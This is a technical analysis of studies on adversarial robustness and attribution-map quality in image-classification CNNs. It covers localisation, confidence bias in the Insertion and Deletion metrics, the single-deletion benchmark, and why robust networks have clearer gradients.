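The networks in each pair also differ in both accuracy and training method, so the pairs can't separate the effects of the two. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, and in four of the five pairs it raised localisation. The less accurate network therefore usually localised better, but the cause could be the attacked images in its training, and the loss of accuracy only a side effect. Four out of five is also weak evidence, because five tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven 37.5% of the time.

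A better design would compare many networks that differ in accuracy but share a training procedure. The five vanilla networks come closest to this, but five points are too few to fit a trend.

### No single best network

Nourelahi and colleagues summarise the trade-off with a Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network beats on one criterion while at least matching them on the rest. The three they name are the robust DenseNet-161, the robust ResNet-50 and the PGD-1 version of AdvProp. The choice among these three depends on how much accuracy one would give up for better localisation.

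On clean accuracy and weakly supervised localisation alone, the vanilla MobileNet-v2 and the vanilla GoogLeNet also belong on the Pareto front. The four networks that are more accurate than both (the vanilla ResNet-50, the vanilla DenseNet-161 and the two AdvProp networks) all localise less well. Someone who wants a small network without adversarial training could wrongly conclude from the published front that no vanilla network is worth considering.

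A front is easy to over-interpret. If two criteria had nothing to do with each other, the expected number of networks on the front would be

$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{12}\approx 3.1$$

with a standard deviation of about 1.2. Finding three or five out of twelve is therefore unremarkable. The front is useful for choosing among these particular networks, but it isn't evidence that accuracy and localisation pull against each other.

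### Do networks become harder to interpret as they become more accurate?

Nourelahi and colleagues weakened their claim about accuracy when they revised the paper. In the original abstract, which still appears on the paper's public listing, they observe that no network was best on all three criteria, which they take to suggest that CNNs are "harder to interpret as they become more accurate". In the revised paper, they claim only that better performance does not bring better explainability.

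The observation doesn't support the original claim. If three rankings of twelve networks were unrelated, the chance that the same network came first in all of them would be

$$12\times\left(\frac1{12}\right)^3=\frac1{144}$$

or about 0.7%. The lack of an overall winner is what anyone should expect when the criteria are unrelated, and a conflict between accuracy and interpretability would need separate evidence.

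The correlations don't support the claim that more accurate networks get worse explanation scores. Those for the two localisation measures have the sign this claim predicts but are close to zero, while the one for Insertion is strong and has the opposite sign. Some individual cases fit the claim, such as the four accurate networks that localise worse than MobileNet-v2 and GoogLeNet. But the AdvProp versions of ResNet-50 are more accurate than the vanilla one and localise better, so the claim fails as a general rule even within one architecture.

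The revised claim has better support if it refers to localisation on correctly labelled images. On randomly drawn images, clean accuracy correlates with the Pointing Game score at about +0.64 and with weakly supervised localisation at about +0.34. If the twelve networks were independent, the first correlation would just pass the 5% significance threshold.

As with the perturbation-based methods, the mislabelled images in the random set could produce this difference on their own. The two ResNet-50s label 58% and 76% of photographs correctly. If a map hits the object 30 percentage points more often when the label is right, the more accurate network would score about 5.4 points higher (0.18 × 30) because it makes fewer mistakes. That would be as large as most of the differences between vanilla and robust networks in the study.

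On unselected images, the more accurate networks tend to score higher, but twelve networks are too few to estimate either correlation precisely.

### AdvProp as a compromise

Nourelahi and colleagues advise practitioners to prefer AdvProp networks, even though they report that these networks are not superior in explainability. The advice is consistent with that finding if the alternative is a vanilla network. AdvProp is worth choosing over vanilla training because it is slightly more accurate and localises slightly better, although a robust network would localise better still.

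On ResNet-50, robust training raised the localisation score by 7.2 points but reduced clean accuracy. The two AdvProp versions raised the score by 2.0 and 4.0 points without that loss, which makes them a good choice for anyone who needs accurate labels and uses the maps as a secondary check.

The evidence for the localisation gain of 2.0 points comes from two trained networks of a single architecture. Training a second vanilla ResNet-50 from a different random start might change the localisation score by a point or two, so the gain is hard to interpret without repeated runs. The accuracy gain has wider support. Xie and colleagues found improvements of 0.4 to 0.8 points on four ResNets of increasing depth, whereas training on the same mixture of images without separate batch normalisation lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points.

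Computation also matters to anyone who has to train the network. *Fast AdvProp* reports that five-step AdvProp takes seven times the computation of vanilla training. When AdvProp was cut to 15 passes through the data to match the vanilla budget, ResNet-50's clean accuracy was 66.8%, compared with 76.2% for vanilla training, which removes the reason for choosing AdvProp. The faster variant reached 76.5% at that budget, but whether it keeps any of the gain in localisation would need a separate test.

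It is also unclear why AdvProp networks fall between the other two. The shared filters could make their maps resemble those of a robust network, while using clean normalisation at test time could make them more like those of a vanilla network. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, showed that the choice of normalisation can greatly affect accuracy. They trained a ResNet-152 on clean and attacked images, with separate normalisation for each. With clean normalisation, the network labelled 79.3% of clean images correctly, about the same as a vanilla network. With adversarial normalisation, it labelled 38.3% of attacked images correctly, about the same as a network trained only on attacked images.

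This suggests drawing the attribution maps for one AdvProp network twice, once with each set of normalisation layers, which would take little compute. If localisation rose to the robust network's level with the adversarial set, the filters would already be good enough and the clean statistics would be lowering localisation. If it did not change, the difference would have to come from the filters.

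### Are the adversarial accuracies for AdvProp credible?

The adversarial accuracies of the two AdvProp networks, 73.6% and 69.0%, are surprisingly high. Xie and colleagues report no test under attack, so their results cannot confirm these figures.

The higher figure would mean that an attack lowers the network's accuracy by only 3.5 points, from 77.1% to 73.6%. The robust ResNet-50, which was trained only on attacked images, falls from 57.9% to 36.1%. If both networks faced the same attack, AdvProp would have doubled the adversarial accuracy of a dedicated defence while also improving clean accuracy. Researchers had been trying to achieve that combination for years, so Xie and colleagues would very likely have reported it in their paper.

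The training procedure gives a further reason for doubt, because the main path, the only one used at test time, never processes an attacked image during training. Some resistance may carry over through the shared filters, but there is no obvious reason it would exceed the resistance of a network trained to withstand attacks. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) says that AdvProp reaches both its best accuracy and its best robustness only with an oracle that knows whether each image is clean or attacked and selects the matching layers, so a single path should not deliver both.

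The limits used in training support the same conclusion. PGD-1 allows changes of at most 1/255 to each input value, and PGD-5 at most 4/255. Over a whole image, the PGD-1 limit allows a change with a Euclidean length of up to about 1.5, half of what Chen and colleagues allowed their attacker. A network trained with PGD-1 would have to withstand changes twice as long as those it was trained on, with almost no loss of accuracy.

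Switching to the auxiliary path would not make the figures much more plausible. Xie and colleagues tried this on clean images with EfficientNet-B0, a smaller CNN with the same 77.1% accuracy as their AdvProp ResNet-50, and its accuracy fell to 73.7%. An adversarial accuracy of 73.6% is therefore about what one would expect from the auxiliary path on clean images.

Measurements of AdvProp under attack can also be badly wrong. *Easy Batch Normalization* (Asadulaev, Panfilov and Filchenkov, 2022) reports results for an AdvProp ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. The network was attacked with 100-step PGD and with AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks used in the RobustBench ranking. At the same $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, accuracy was 29.4% under PGD and 78.3% under AutoAttack. An ensemble of strong attacks should reduce accuracy about as much as any one of them,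 or more. Here accuracy was 49 points higher under the ensemble, so at least one of the tests did not measure what it was supposed to. Using different normalisation layers in the two tests could produce such a gap, but the paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy.

Something similar could explain the figures for the twelve networks. An attack computed through one set of layers is much weaker when the network classifies the image through the other, and a weak attack or a small budget would have the same effect. The number of attack steps also matters. When Xie and Yuille mixed clean and attacked images in training without separating the normalisation, the network's accuracy kept falling as the attack ran longer, down to 20.9% after 2,000 steps. A short test would therefore have overstated its robustness.

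The two figures may still be right. Running AutoAttack on the two networks through their main layers, with gradients computed through those same layers, would show whether they are. Until then, the correlation of +0.53, which leaves out AdvProp, is the safer one to quote for adversarial accuracy and localisation. If the AdvProp networks' true adversarial accuracy is close to that of the vanilla networks, the correlation for all twelve would probably rise towards +0.53.

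### What adversarial accuracy leaves out

Adversarial accuracy is the only measure of out-of-distribution performance in the twelve-network comparison, which includes no tests on blurred, restyled or otherwise shifted photographs. Even if it were measured perfectly, it would show only part of how the networks perform out of distribution.

Networks with high adversarial accuracy can resist corruption better than ordinary networks on one dataset and worse on another. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) evaluated a robust ResNet-50, trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3, on the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C. The network labelled 31.1% of them correctly, fewer than ordinary networks did. A version trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255 labelled 23.8% correctly. On the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, however, the adversarially trained networks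 were the most accurate of all those tested.

Part of the accuracy lost on ImageNet-C has little to do with what the filters learned. Correcting the batch-normalisation statistics for the corrupted images raised the first robust network's accuracy from 31.1% to 46.9% without retraining. Scores on shifted data also depend on details like these statistics, so replacing adversarial accuracy with ImageNet-C accuracy would not by itself give a clean measure.

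Results can also differ between natural-shift tests. In *Fast AdvProp*, a ResNet-50 trained with a shortened run of AdvProp did worse than the vanilla ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C but better on Stylized-ImageNet, where shape matters more than texture.

Whether networks that perform better also have better explanations can depend on whether performance is measured by adversarial accuracy or by accuracy on corrupted images. From best to worst, the published order of the three kinds of ResNet-50 on adversarial accuracy is AdvProp, robust, vanilla. On ImageNet-C, the order is AdvProp, vanilla, robust, if we combine the result for robust networks with another paper's result. *Fast AdvProp* found that fully trained AdvProp beats vanilla training on that benchmark. The order for localisation is robust, AdvProp, vanilla, which has a rank correlation of +0.5 with adversarial accuracy and −0.5 with accuracy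 on corrupted images. Three cases are too few to establish either relationship, but the change of sign means that a result about adversarial accuracy can't be assumed to hold for out-of-distribution performance in general.

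## Comparing explanation scores between networks that differ in confidence

Robust training improved localisation only for some attribution methods and architectures. The twelve-network study's Insertion and Deletion results seem much clearer. In all five pairs, the vanilla network has the better (higher) Insertion score and the robust network has the better (lower) Deletion score. Nourelahi and colleagues found both differences significant (p < 0.002) in every family of attribution methods. These results conflict if the two scores measure only how well a map ranks the pixels, because robust training would then make the ranking worse according to Insertion and better according to Deletion.

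### Both areas grow with confidence

Let $q(t)$ be the probability of the target class once a fraction $t$ of the pixels has changed, and let $c$ be the network's confidence on the complete photograph. The area under the curve is

$$A=\int_0^1 q(t)\,dt=c\int_0^1\frac{q(t)}{c}\,dt$$

The integral on the right depends on the shape of the curve, or how quickly the probability falls or recovers relative to $c$. The factor $c$ in front of it does not depend on the map. If one network's probabilities were half of another's at every step, both of its areas would be half as large, so its map would score worse on Insertion and better on Deletion.

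On correctly labelled images, the five vanilla networks have mean confidences between 0.78 and 0.90, and the five robust networks between 0.41 and 0.66. Adversarial training probably lowers confidence because the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, and a robust network still mislabels many of the attacked images it trains on.

This difference nearly determines which network gets the higher Insertion score, regardless of the attribution maps. An Insertion curve ends at the network's confidence on the complete photograph, so the area under it can exceed that value only if some incomplete image gets a higher probability than the whole one. The robust ResNet-50 has a mean confidence of 0.56, while the vanilla version has an Insertion score of 0.727, so even a perfect map could hardly have given the robust network the higher score. The same is true of the other four pairs.

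Individual images show the same effect. For a photograph of a pay phone, the CAM maps of the vanilla and robust GoogLeNet look alike, but the vanilla network's map scores better on Insertion and the robust network's map scores better on Deletion. For a drumstick, the Meaningful Perturbation maps of both ResNet-50s are poor, but the robust network's map gets an excellent Deletion score of 0.01, compared with 0.03 for the vanilla network's.

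### A correlation of 0.86 that means disagreement

Nourelahi and colleagues measured how closely the scores follow confidence and one another, using Spearman correlations.

| Quantities compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Mean confidence and mean Deletion score of a network | 0.88 |
| Confidence and Deletion score on single images | 0.78 |
| Insertion and Deletion | 0.86 |
| Pointing Game and weakly supervised localisation | 0.82 |
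| Either localisation score and Insertion | 0.08 to 0.18 |
| Either localisation score and Deletion | −0.10 to −0.09 |

A good map should have a high Insertion score and a low Deletion score, so the two scores would be negatively correlated if they ranked maps similarly by quality. Their correlation is instead 0.86, which means that maps that do well on one usually do badly on the other. The two localisation scores agree with each other but have almost no relationship with Insertion or Deletion. Averaging all four metrics into a single explainability score would therefore combine two that agree with two that largely cancel.

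The bias also affects comparisons between ordinary networks. Ranked by confidence, the five vanilla networks are GoogLeNet, AlexNet, MobileNet-v2, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161. Their published Deletion scores rise in that order, from 0.073 to 0.135. An exact match would occur by chance one time in 120.

The AdvProp versions of ResNet-50 allow a fairer comparison because their confidences, 0.90 and 0.91, are close to the vanilla version's 0.89. Their Insertion scores are higher (0.778 and 0.796 against 0.727), and the small difference in confidence cannot explain a gap of that size. However, their Deletion scores are slightly worse (0.112 and 0.121 against 0.108). This may be because AdvProp networks recognise incomplete images more easily, which would keep the probability higher throughout both procedures, whatever the map looked like.

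Insertion and Deletion can disagree even on the same network. *Making Sense of Dependence* reports that, for its own attribution method on MobileNet-v2, changing the grid size worsened Insertion from 0.402 to 0.340 but improved Deletion from 0.097 to 0.090. According to the paper, maps that pick out a few regions sharply score well on Deletion, whereas spread-out maps, such as those of RISE, score well on Insertion. So although confidence is the main reason the metrics disagree about vanilla and robust networks, it is probably not the only one.

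### Dividing by confidence: an example with ResNet-50

The simplest correction is to divide each area by the network's mean confidence. The calculation below uses the published means and is only illustrative.

| | Vanilla ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.727 | 0.496 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.108 | 0.057 |
| Insertion divided by confidence | 0.82 | 0.89 |
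| Deletion divided by confidence | 0.12 | 0.10 |

After the division, the robust network leads on Insertion in all five pairs and on Deletion in four. The exception is GoogLeNet, where the robust version scores 0.10 on Deletion and the vanilla version 0.09. The reversal on Insertion shows how much the published ranking depends on confidence. It doesn't establish that the robust networks have better maps, because the correction has several flaws.

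The comparison divides the mean area by the mean confidence, which is different from dividing on each image and then averaging. Suppose a network has confidences of 0.9 and 0.2 on two images and areas of 0.72 and 0.08. The ratios are 0.8 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.6, but the ratio of the means is 0.73 because it weights each image by its confidence. The difference matters more for the robust ResNet-50, whose confidence has a standard deviation of 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the vanilla one.

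The division also does not account for the network's confidence on a blank image, where the Insertion curve begins and the Deletion curve ends. The resulting error in the means is small, because the probabilities for a blank image add up to one and the target class therefore gets 0.001 on average if every class is the target equally often. The error could be large for a single image if the network assigned blank images mostly to that image's target class.

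A more serious problem is that lower confidence does not simply shrink the curve by a constant factor. Suppose that the target's logit exceeds the other 999 logits, all equal, by $m$, and that Deletion reduces this lead steadily to zero. The area is then

$$\frac1m\ln\frac{e^m+999}{1{,}000}$$

With $m=9$, the confidence is 0.89 and the area is 0.245. Dividing every logit by 1.26 doesn't change the predicted label or the order of the pixels in any map computed from the logit's gradient, but it lowers the confidence to 0.56 and the area to 0.115. The area divided by the confidence is then 0.28 for the original network and 0.20 for the rescaled one, so the rescaled network appears 26% better even though its map ranks the pixels in the same order.

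The robust ResNet-50 leads by only 16% on corrected Deletion, so this flaw alone could explain its lead. On Insertion, the flaw puts the less confident network at a disadvantage, so the robust network's lead there is harder to dismiss.

### Other corrections

*Poly-CAM* (2022) combines the metrics by subtracting Deletion from Insertion. This is convenient for comparing attribution methods on one network, but the difference still contains the factor $c$. The vanilla network scores higher in all five pairs because its advantage on Insertion is larger than its disadvantage on Deletion. For ResNet-50, the vanilla version scores 0.62 and the robust one 0.44.

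*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) proposes counting how many of the highest-ranked pixels must be removed before the predicted label changes. Unlike Deletion, this count reflects the scores of rival classes. Dividing all the logits by a positive constant doesn't affect it, because the largest logit remains the largest. But a network whose top two classes are nearly tied will change its label early under almost any ordering of the pixels, so the count still depends on the gap between those classes as well as on the attribution map.

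*EvalAttAI* (2023), which compares robust and non-robust networks on small CIFAR-10 images, normalises scores against a baseline that uses random noise in place of the attribution map. This keeps a network from scoring higher just because it copes well with missing pixels in general. The correction is imperfect because random noise removes scattered pixels, while most maps remove connected regions. Chen and colleagues found that robust networks filter out pixel-level noise in their early layers, so a scattered baseline may be easier for them than for vanilla networks.

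All three approaches are reasonable for comparing methods on a single network. But Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using Insertion and Deletion to compare networks with very different confidences.

### The confidence gap in newer networks

The robust networks in the 2022 comparison labelled between 40% and 66% of clean photographs correctly, and more accurate ones now exist. If these newer networks were as confident as ordinary networks, the bias would affect only comparisons that used the older ones.

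*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports the confidence of robust networks from the RobustBench collection on correctly labelled images. On ImageNet, where the paper considers only networks with at least 70% clean accuracy, robust networks have a confidence of 60–70%, whereas standard ones often reach 85% or more. On CIFAR-10, robust networks also have a confidence of 60–70%, while standard ones often reach 95% or more.

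Salvatore and colleagues give these rough ranges to justify a confidence threshold in a different experiment. The ranges suggest a smaller confidence gap than in most of the 2022 pairs, but it would still affect the scores. If the robust network's confidence were 0.65, the other network's were 0.85, and their curves had the same shape, the robust network's areas would be 24% smaller. A new comparison using current robust networks would therefore need a metric that does not depend on confidence.

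### Masked images are unlike the training data

Even with a perfect correction for confidence, both metrics would still face Sundararajan and colleagues' objection that the probability may drop only because the network never trained on images with holes. The pixels used to fill the holes can also carry meaning. Nourelahi and colleagues give the example of a matchstick photograph, in which dark pixels look like darkness rather than missing information.

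Hesse and colleagues provide a way to estimate the size of this effect. They divided each ImageNet photograph into 16 patches and deleted the one whose loss hurt the network most. The accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 41.9%. After they fine-tuned the network on images with deleted patches, it fell only from 76.9% to 54.0%. The drop shrank from 34 points to 23, so about a third of the original drop came from the network's unfamiliarity with holes rather than the loss of necessary information. These images were missing only one patch, whereas deletion continues until nothing is left, so most of its curve comes from images that are much less like photographs.

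The size of the effect may also differ between standard and robust networks. Salvatore and colleagues used gradient ascent from random noise to find images that a network assigns to a class with high confidence. For a standard ResNet-50, these images varied in more than 130,000 of the 150,528 possible dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs of a class. For more robust networks, they varied in fewer dimensions. A standard network can therefore be confident about a very wide range of unrecognizable images. Grey-patched photographs differ from these images, but the result is a reason not to assume that both kinds of network respond to unfamiliar input in the same way.

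Filling the removed pixels with blur, as in *Poly-CAM*, makes the holes less abrupt, but the images are still not normal. Retraining the network on images with pixels removed makes such images part of its training data, but each attribution method is then evaluated on a different network.

### Deleting one patch at a time

Hesse and colleagues designed their benchmark, the in-domain single-deletion score, to avoid both faults. It works as follows.

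1. Starting from a trained network, continue training for 30 passes through ImageNet. In half of the images, replace one randomly chosen patch out of 16 with zeros.
2. For each test photograph, delete each of the 16 patches in turn, restoring the others, and record how far the target's logit drops.
3. Add up the attribution map's values within each patch.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the 16 drops and the 16 sums, and average it over all test images.

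In symbols, with $r$ for the rank correlation, $a_{n,m}$ for the attribution in patch $m$ of image $n$, and $x_n^{(m)}$ for the image without that patch, the score is

$$S=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Big(\big(a_{n,m}\big)_{m=1}^{16},\;\big(z_y(x_n)-z_y(x_n^{(m)})\big)_{m=1}^{16}\Big)$$

The score is 1 if the map always ranks the patches by their true effect and about 0 if it ranks them at random. It avoids the confidence bias because it depends only on the order of the drops, which stays the same if all of them are halved. It avoids the masked-image problem because the network has trained on images with this kind of hole. Patches are chosen at random during training, so their position cannot become a clue to the label.

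Fine-tuning could produce a different network from the one that needs explaining. To check this, Hesse and colleagues compared the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned ResNet-50 gave to the correct class. These differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. The ranking of methods barely changed with the random seed (correlations of at least 0.996) or with the choice of zeros, noise or blur to fill the deleted patch (0.96 to 0.99).

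The measurement is coarse because each patch is 56 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image. The score therefore cannot distinguish a map that traces an outline from one that fills the same patches with a blob. Deleting patches one at a time also misses redundant evidence. If the network can recognise a bicycle from either wheel, removing one barely changes the logit, so both wheels appear unimportant.

### GradCAM keeps its rank better than RISE

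Hesse and colleagues tested 23 methods, including variants of the same method and two networks with built-in explanations. The table compares some of them on ResNet-50 under the new score and under incremental deletion, which removes patches cumulatively, as the Deletion metric removes pixels. Higher is better in both columns, but scores can't be compared between columns.

| Method | Single deletion, fine-tuned | Incremental deletion |
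|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, uniform baseline | 0.255 | 0.198 |
| GradCAM | 0.236 | 0.537 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 | 0.162 |
| RISE | 0.131 | 0.480 |
| Gradient | 0.127 | 0.196 |

GradCAM and RISE, the two best methods in the twelve-network study, also do very well on incremental deletion. Under the new score, GradCAM stays near the top but RISE does no better than the plain gradient. RISE builds its maps from the network's responses to masked images, so a metric based on similar images may have inflated its score.

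None of these methods is good in absolute terms, since the best correlation on a standard ResNet-50 is about 0.25. The networks with built-in explanations score higher. B-cos ResNet-50, whose layers encourage weights to align with the input patterns they respond to, reaches 0.314. BagNet-33, which classifies an image by combining evidence from small local regions, reaches 0.797. BagNet's lead is partly due to the test, because deleting patches one at a time treats each patch as contributing separately, which is close to how BagNet works.

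### Effects of depth, width and normalisation

The score can be compared between networks, so Hesse and colleagues could vary one design choice at a time and record whether most attribution methods improved.

The scores fell as ResNets grew from 18 to 152 layers, and most methods also scored lower on a wider ResNet-50. Compared with ResNet-50, maps were more faithful for VGG-16 and less faithful for the transformer ViT-B/16.

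Removing batch normalisation from ResNet-50 improved every attribution method tested, and also removing the bias terms (the constants that layers add to their outputs) improved nearly all of them further. Before fine-tuning, clean accuracy was 76.1% for the standard network, 75.8% without batch normalisation, and 73.5% without either batch normalisation or bias terms. At least the first change therefore improves the maps with little loss of accuracy, and it requires no attacked images.

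Maps computed from the logit also scored higher than maps computed from the probability after softmax. This is less informative than it seems because the benchmark defines importance as a drop in the logit, so a map that correctly explained the probability could still score lower.

Hesse and colleagues plotted each network's best score against its clean accuracy and found that more accurate networks tended to have less faithful maps. They present this as the first large-scale empirical confirmation of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The twelve-network study found no clear relationship between accuracy and localisation, but the two results are compatible because a less faithful map can still highlight the object.

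The evidence for a trade-off is limited because it comes from only eleven networks, seven of which are variants of ResNet-50 or deeper and shallower ResNets. Depth raises accuracy but also makes a network harder to approximate patch by patch, so the pattern may reflect complexity more than accuracy. The network without batch normalisation also shows that explanations can improve with almost no loss of accuracy.

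The benchmark included no adversarially trained networks, so it does not yet show whether robust training makes maps more faithful. It might help, because Chen and colleagues found that robust networks rely on simpler features. Thirty passes of ordinary fine-tuning would probably destroy much of a network's robustness, so a test would need adversarial fine-tuning, with attacks applied to the images whose patches have been deleted.

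### Changing only the final layer

Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) showed in *How to Probe* that the final classification layer alone can have a large effect on attribution maps. For each trained network, they froze everything except that layer and trained two replacements for it with different losses, so both resulting networks computed exactly the same features. When researchers compare vanilla and robust networks, however, they usually attribute any difference in the maps to the features that the networks have learned.

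One loss was the usual cross-entropy, which compares the classes with one another through softmax. The other was binary cross-entropy, which passes each logit through a sigmoid and treats the presence of each class as a separate yes-or-no prediction. Gairola and colleagues scored the maps by tiling four photographs of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid and measuring the share of positive attribution that fell on the photograph of the target class. A map spread evenly over the grid would score 25%.

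The results below are for conventional ResNet-50s and layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer. CLIP was trained on images paired with text, and the other three networks were trained on images without labels.

| Pre-training | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |
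| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| MoCov2 | 50% | 80% |
| DINO | 52% | 92% |

These gains of 18 to 40 points are far larger than any difference in localisation between the vanilla and robust networks of the 2022 study, although the tests differ. Integrated Gradients and LIME improved too. The choice of pre-training had a limited effect, and no scheme was consistently best.

The likely cause is a freedom that softmax leaves in the weights. If $a$ stands for the frozen features and $w_k$ for the weights of class $k$, adding the same vector $v$ to the weights of every class changes no probability:

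$$\frac{e^{(w_c+v)^\top a}}{\sum_k e^{(w_k+v)^\top a}}=\frac{e^{w_c^\top a}}{\sum_k e^{w_k^\top a}}$$

Suppose that $v$ responds to blue sky. A patch of sky then raises all 1,000 logits equally, so it does not affect the predicted label, but an attribution map computed from any one logit will highlight it. Gairola and colleagues constructed two final layers that differed only in this way and gave identical predictions on every image. For the same class, one had a localisation score of 65.7% and the other 11.9%. Binary cross-entropy prevents this equal shift because raising the logit of an absent class increases the loss.

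The shift cancels out of the gradient of the softmax probability because the probabilities that weight the rival gradients add up to one. It therefore affects Gradient maps computed from the logit but not those computed from the probability. This is a reason to prefer the probability, although the logit did better on the single-deletion benchmark.

On conventional networks, GradCAM and a method that multiplies each input by its gradient showed no consistent improvement. Gairola and colleagues attribute the second method's result to the noisy input gradients of these networks. Replacing the linear layer with a three-layer B-cos classifier helped further in most cases, raising DINO's score with Integrated Gradients from 70% to 89% and its accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1%. A classifier with three ordinary layers lowered the localisation score on ImageNet.

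None of the frozen networks had been adversarially trained. Adversarial training normally changes every layer, including the final one, so part of the difference between vanilla and robust maps could come from the final layer alone. Freezing both ResNet-50s and training a new final layer for each on clean images with binary cross-entropy would show how much of the difference remains when only the features differ.

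## Why the gradients of robust networks look clearer

In the twelve-network comparison, robust training improved localisation only for methods that differentiate down to the pixels, so any explanation of the gain has to start with the input gradient. An ordinary network's gradient usually looks like static, whereas a robust network's shows parts of the photographed object. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, got the same effect without attacked training images, by penalising large gradients during training and by adding random noise to the training images.

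Researchers have proposed three explanations. Robust networks may have gradients that resemble the image, that point towards other realistic images, or that are large at only a few pixels. A gradient could have all three properties, but the explanations make different predictions for other attack norms and budgets.

### Alignment with the image

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, define a network's robustness at an image $x$ as the Euclidean length of the smallest change that alters the predicted label. For a linear classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of $w^\top x$, this distance is

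$$\rho(x)=\frac{|w^\top x|}{\|w\|}=\|x\|\,|\cos\delta|$$

where $\delta$ is the angle between $x$ and $w$. The gradient of the score is $w$ for every image, so the distance to the decision boundary also measures how well the gradient lines up with the image. Etmann and colleagues call this quantity the alignment.

For a two-pixel image $x=(3,4)$, the weights $w=(4,3)$ give a score $w \cdot x$ of 24. The length of $w$ is 5, so the boundary is 24/5 = 4.8 away. With $w=(3,4)$, the gradient is a copy of the image and the distance is 25/5 = 5. No other weights give a larger distance, because setting both pixels to zero always reaches the boundary, and that change has length 5.

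A ReLU network is linear only in pieces, and its layers also add constants, the bias terms. Each logit is exactly the sum of $x^\top\nabla_x z_k$ and a remainder that comes from the biases, including the means that batch normalisation stores. Let $g$ be the gradient of the gap between the predicted class's logit and that of its nearest rival, and let $\beta$ be the gap between their remainders. Extending the current linear piece as far as the boundary gives an estimate $\tilde\rho$ of the distance, with the bound

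$$\tilde\rho(x)\le\frac{|x^\top g|}{\|g\|}+\frac{|\beta|}{\|g\|}$$

The first term on the right is the alignment of the image with $g$. If the bias term is small, a robust network must therefore have a well-aligned gradient. If the bias term is large, the network can be robust even though its gradient is poorly aligned with the image. In a ReLU network without biases, the estimated distance equals this alignment.

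The bias term also depends on arbitrary choices in how the image is encoded. If preprocessing subtracts 3.5 from both pixels of the example, the image becomes (−0.5, 0.5), and the classifier with weights (4, 3) needs a bias of 24.5 to give the same score of 24. The boundary is still 4.8 away and the gradient is the same, but the alignment drops from 4.8 to 0.1 and the bias term is 4.9.

Etmann and colleagues tested the relation on ImageNet and on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. They made networks robust by double backpropagation, which adds a multiple of the squared length of the loss gradient to the training loss. This method uses no attacked images. By varying the multiple, they obtained 16 networks for MNIST and seven fine-tuned ResNet-50s for ImageNet. To estimate the distance to the boundary, they made 1,000 adversarial examples per network using three kinds of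 attack.

On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median robustness under all three attacks. On MNIST, it rose and then levelled off, apparently because of the bias term. In the less robust MNIST networks, $x^\top g$ accounted for close to 100% of the score gap, but its share quickly fell below half at a median robustness of about 2.4, where the alignment stopped rising. On ImageNet, its share rose from about 40% to almost 100%, so those networks became more like the linear example as they became more robust.

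The relation is much weaker for individual images. In an MNIST network, images further from the decision boundary also had better-aligned gradients, but an ImageNet network showed no visible correlation. In the ImageNet network, the inner product of image and gradient was negative about as often as positive, and its spread grew with robustness. A clear gradient on one photograph is therefore no evidence that the network is robust on that photograph.

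The angles for real images are also very different from those in the two-pixel example. A 224 × 224 colour image with typical values of 0.5 has a length of about 194. If the decision boundary is a distance of 3 from the image and there is no bias term, the cosine between image and gradient is about 0.015. This is six times the typical value for a random direction, but the angle is still 89 degrees. Alignment also depends on the signs of the gradient, while most attribution maps show only magnitudes. A gradient that is positive on one side of an outline and negative on the other could therefore produce a very clear map with almost no alignment.

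Etmann and colleagues warn against treating alignment as interpretability. The background pixels of an MNIST digit are zero, so they contribute nothing to the inner product, even if the map correctly marks the absence of a stroke there, such as the gap on the left of a 3 that distinguishes it from an 8. They still expect alignment and interpretability to increase together for most kinds of image.

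### Robustness to changes away from the data

Most arrays of 150,528 numbers look like static, and photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of such arrays. Srinivas and colleagues model photographs as lying on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A small on-manifold change, such as turning an animal's head slightly, produces another plausible photograph. Adding static is an off-manifold change, which moves the image away from the surface.

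Their main theorem connects the network's response to such changes with the direction of its gradient. Let $u$ be random noise with the same small variance $\sigma^2$ in every input value, and let $u_{\text{off}}$ be its off-manifold part. For small noise, the output $f$ changes by about $\nabla f^\top u$, and the average square of this change is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$. Off-manifold noise picks up only the off-manifold part of the gradient, so as the noise shrinks,

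$$\frac{\mathbb E\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb E\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

A network whose output barely changes under off-manifold noise thus has a gradient that lies almost entirely along the manifold. This holds for any differentiable function, including a deep convolutional network, but it explains little by itself, because for small noise, off-manifold robustness and having a gradient along the manifold are the same property. The explanation also requires that robust training makes networks robust to off-manifold noise, and that gradients along the manifold look clear to people.

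The penalties in robust training treat all directions alike, but Srinivas and colleagues argue that the classification loss does not. A network must respond to some on-manifold changes to tell classes apart, so penalizing those responses works against accuracy. Responding to off-manifold changes doesn't help it classify the training images, so training can remove that response without reducing accuracy on them.

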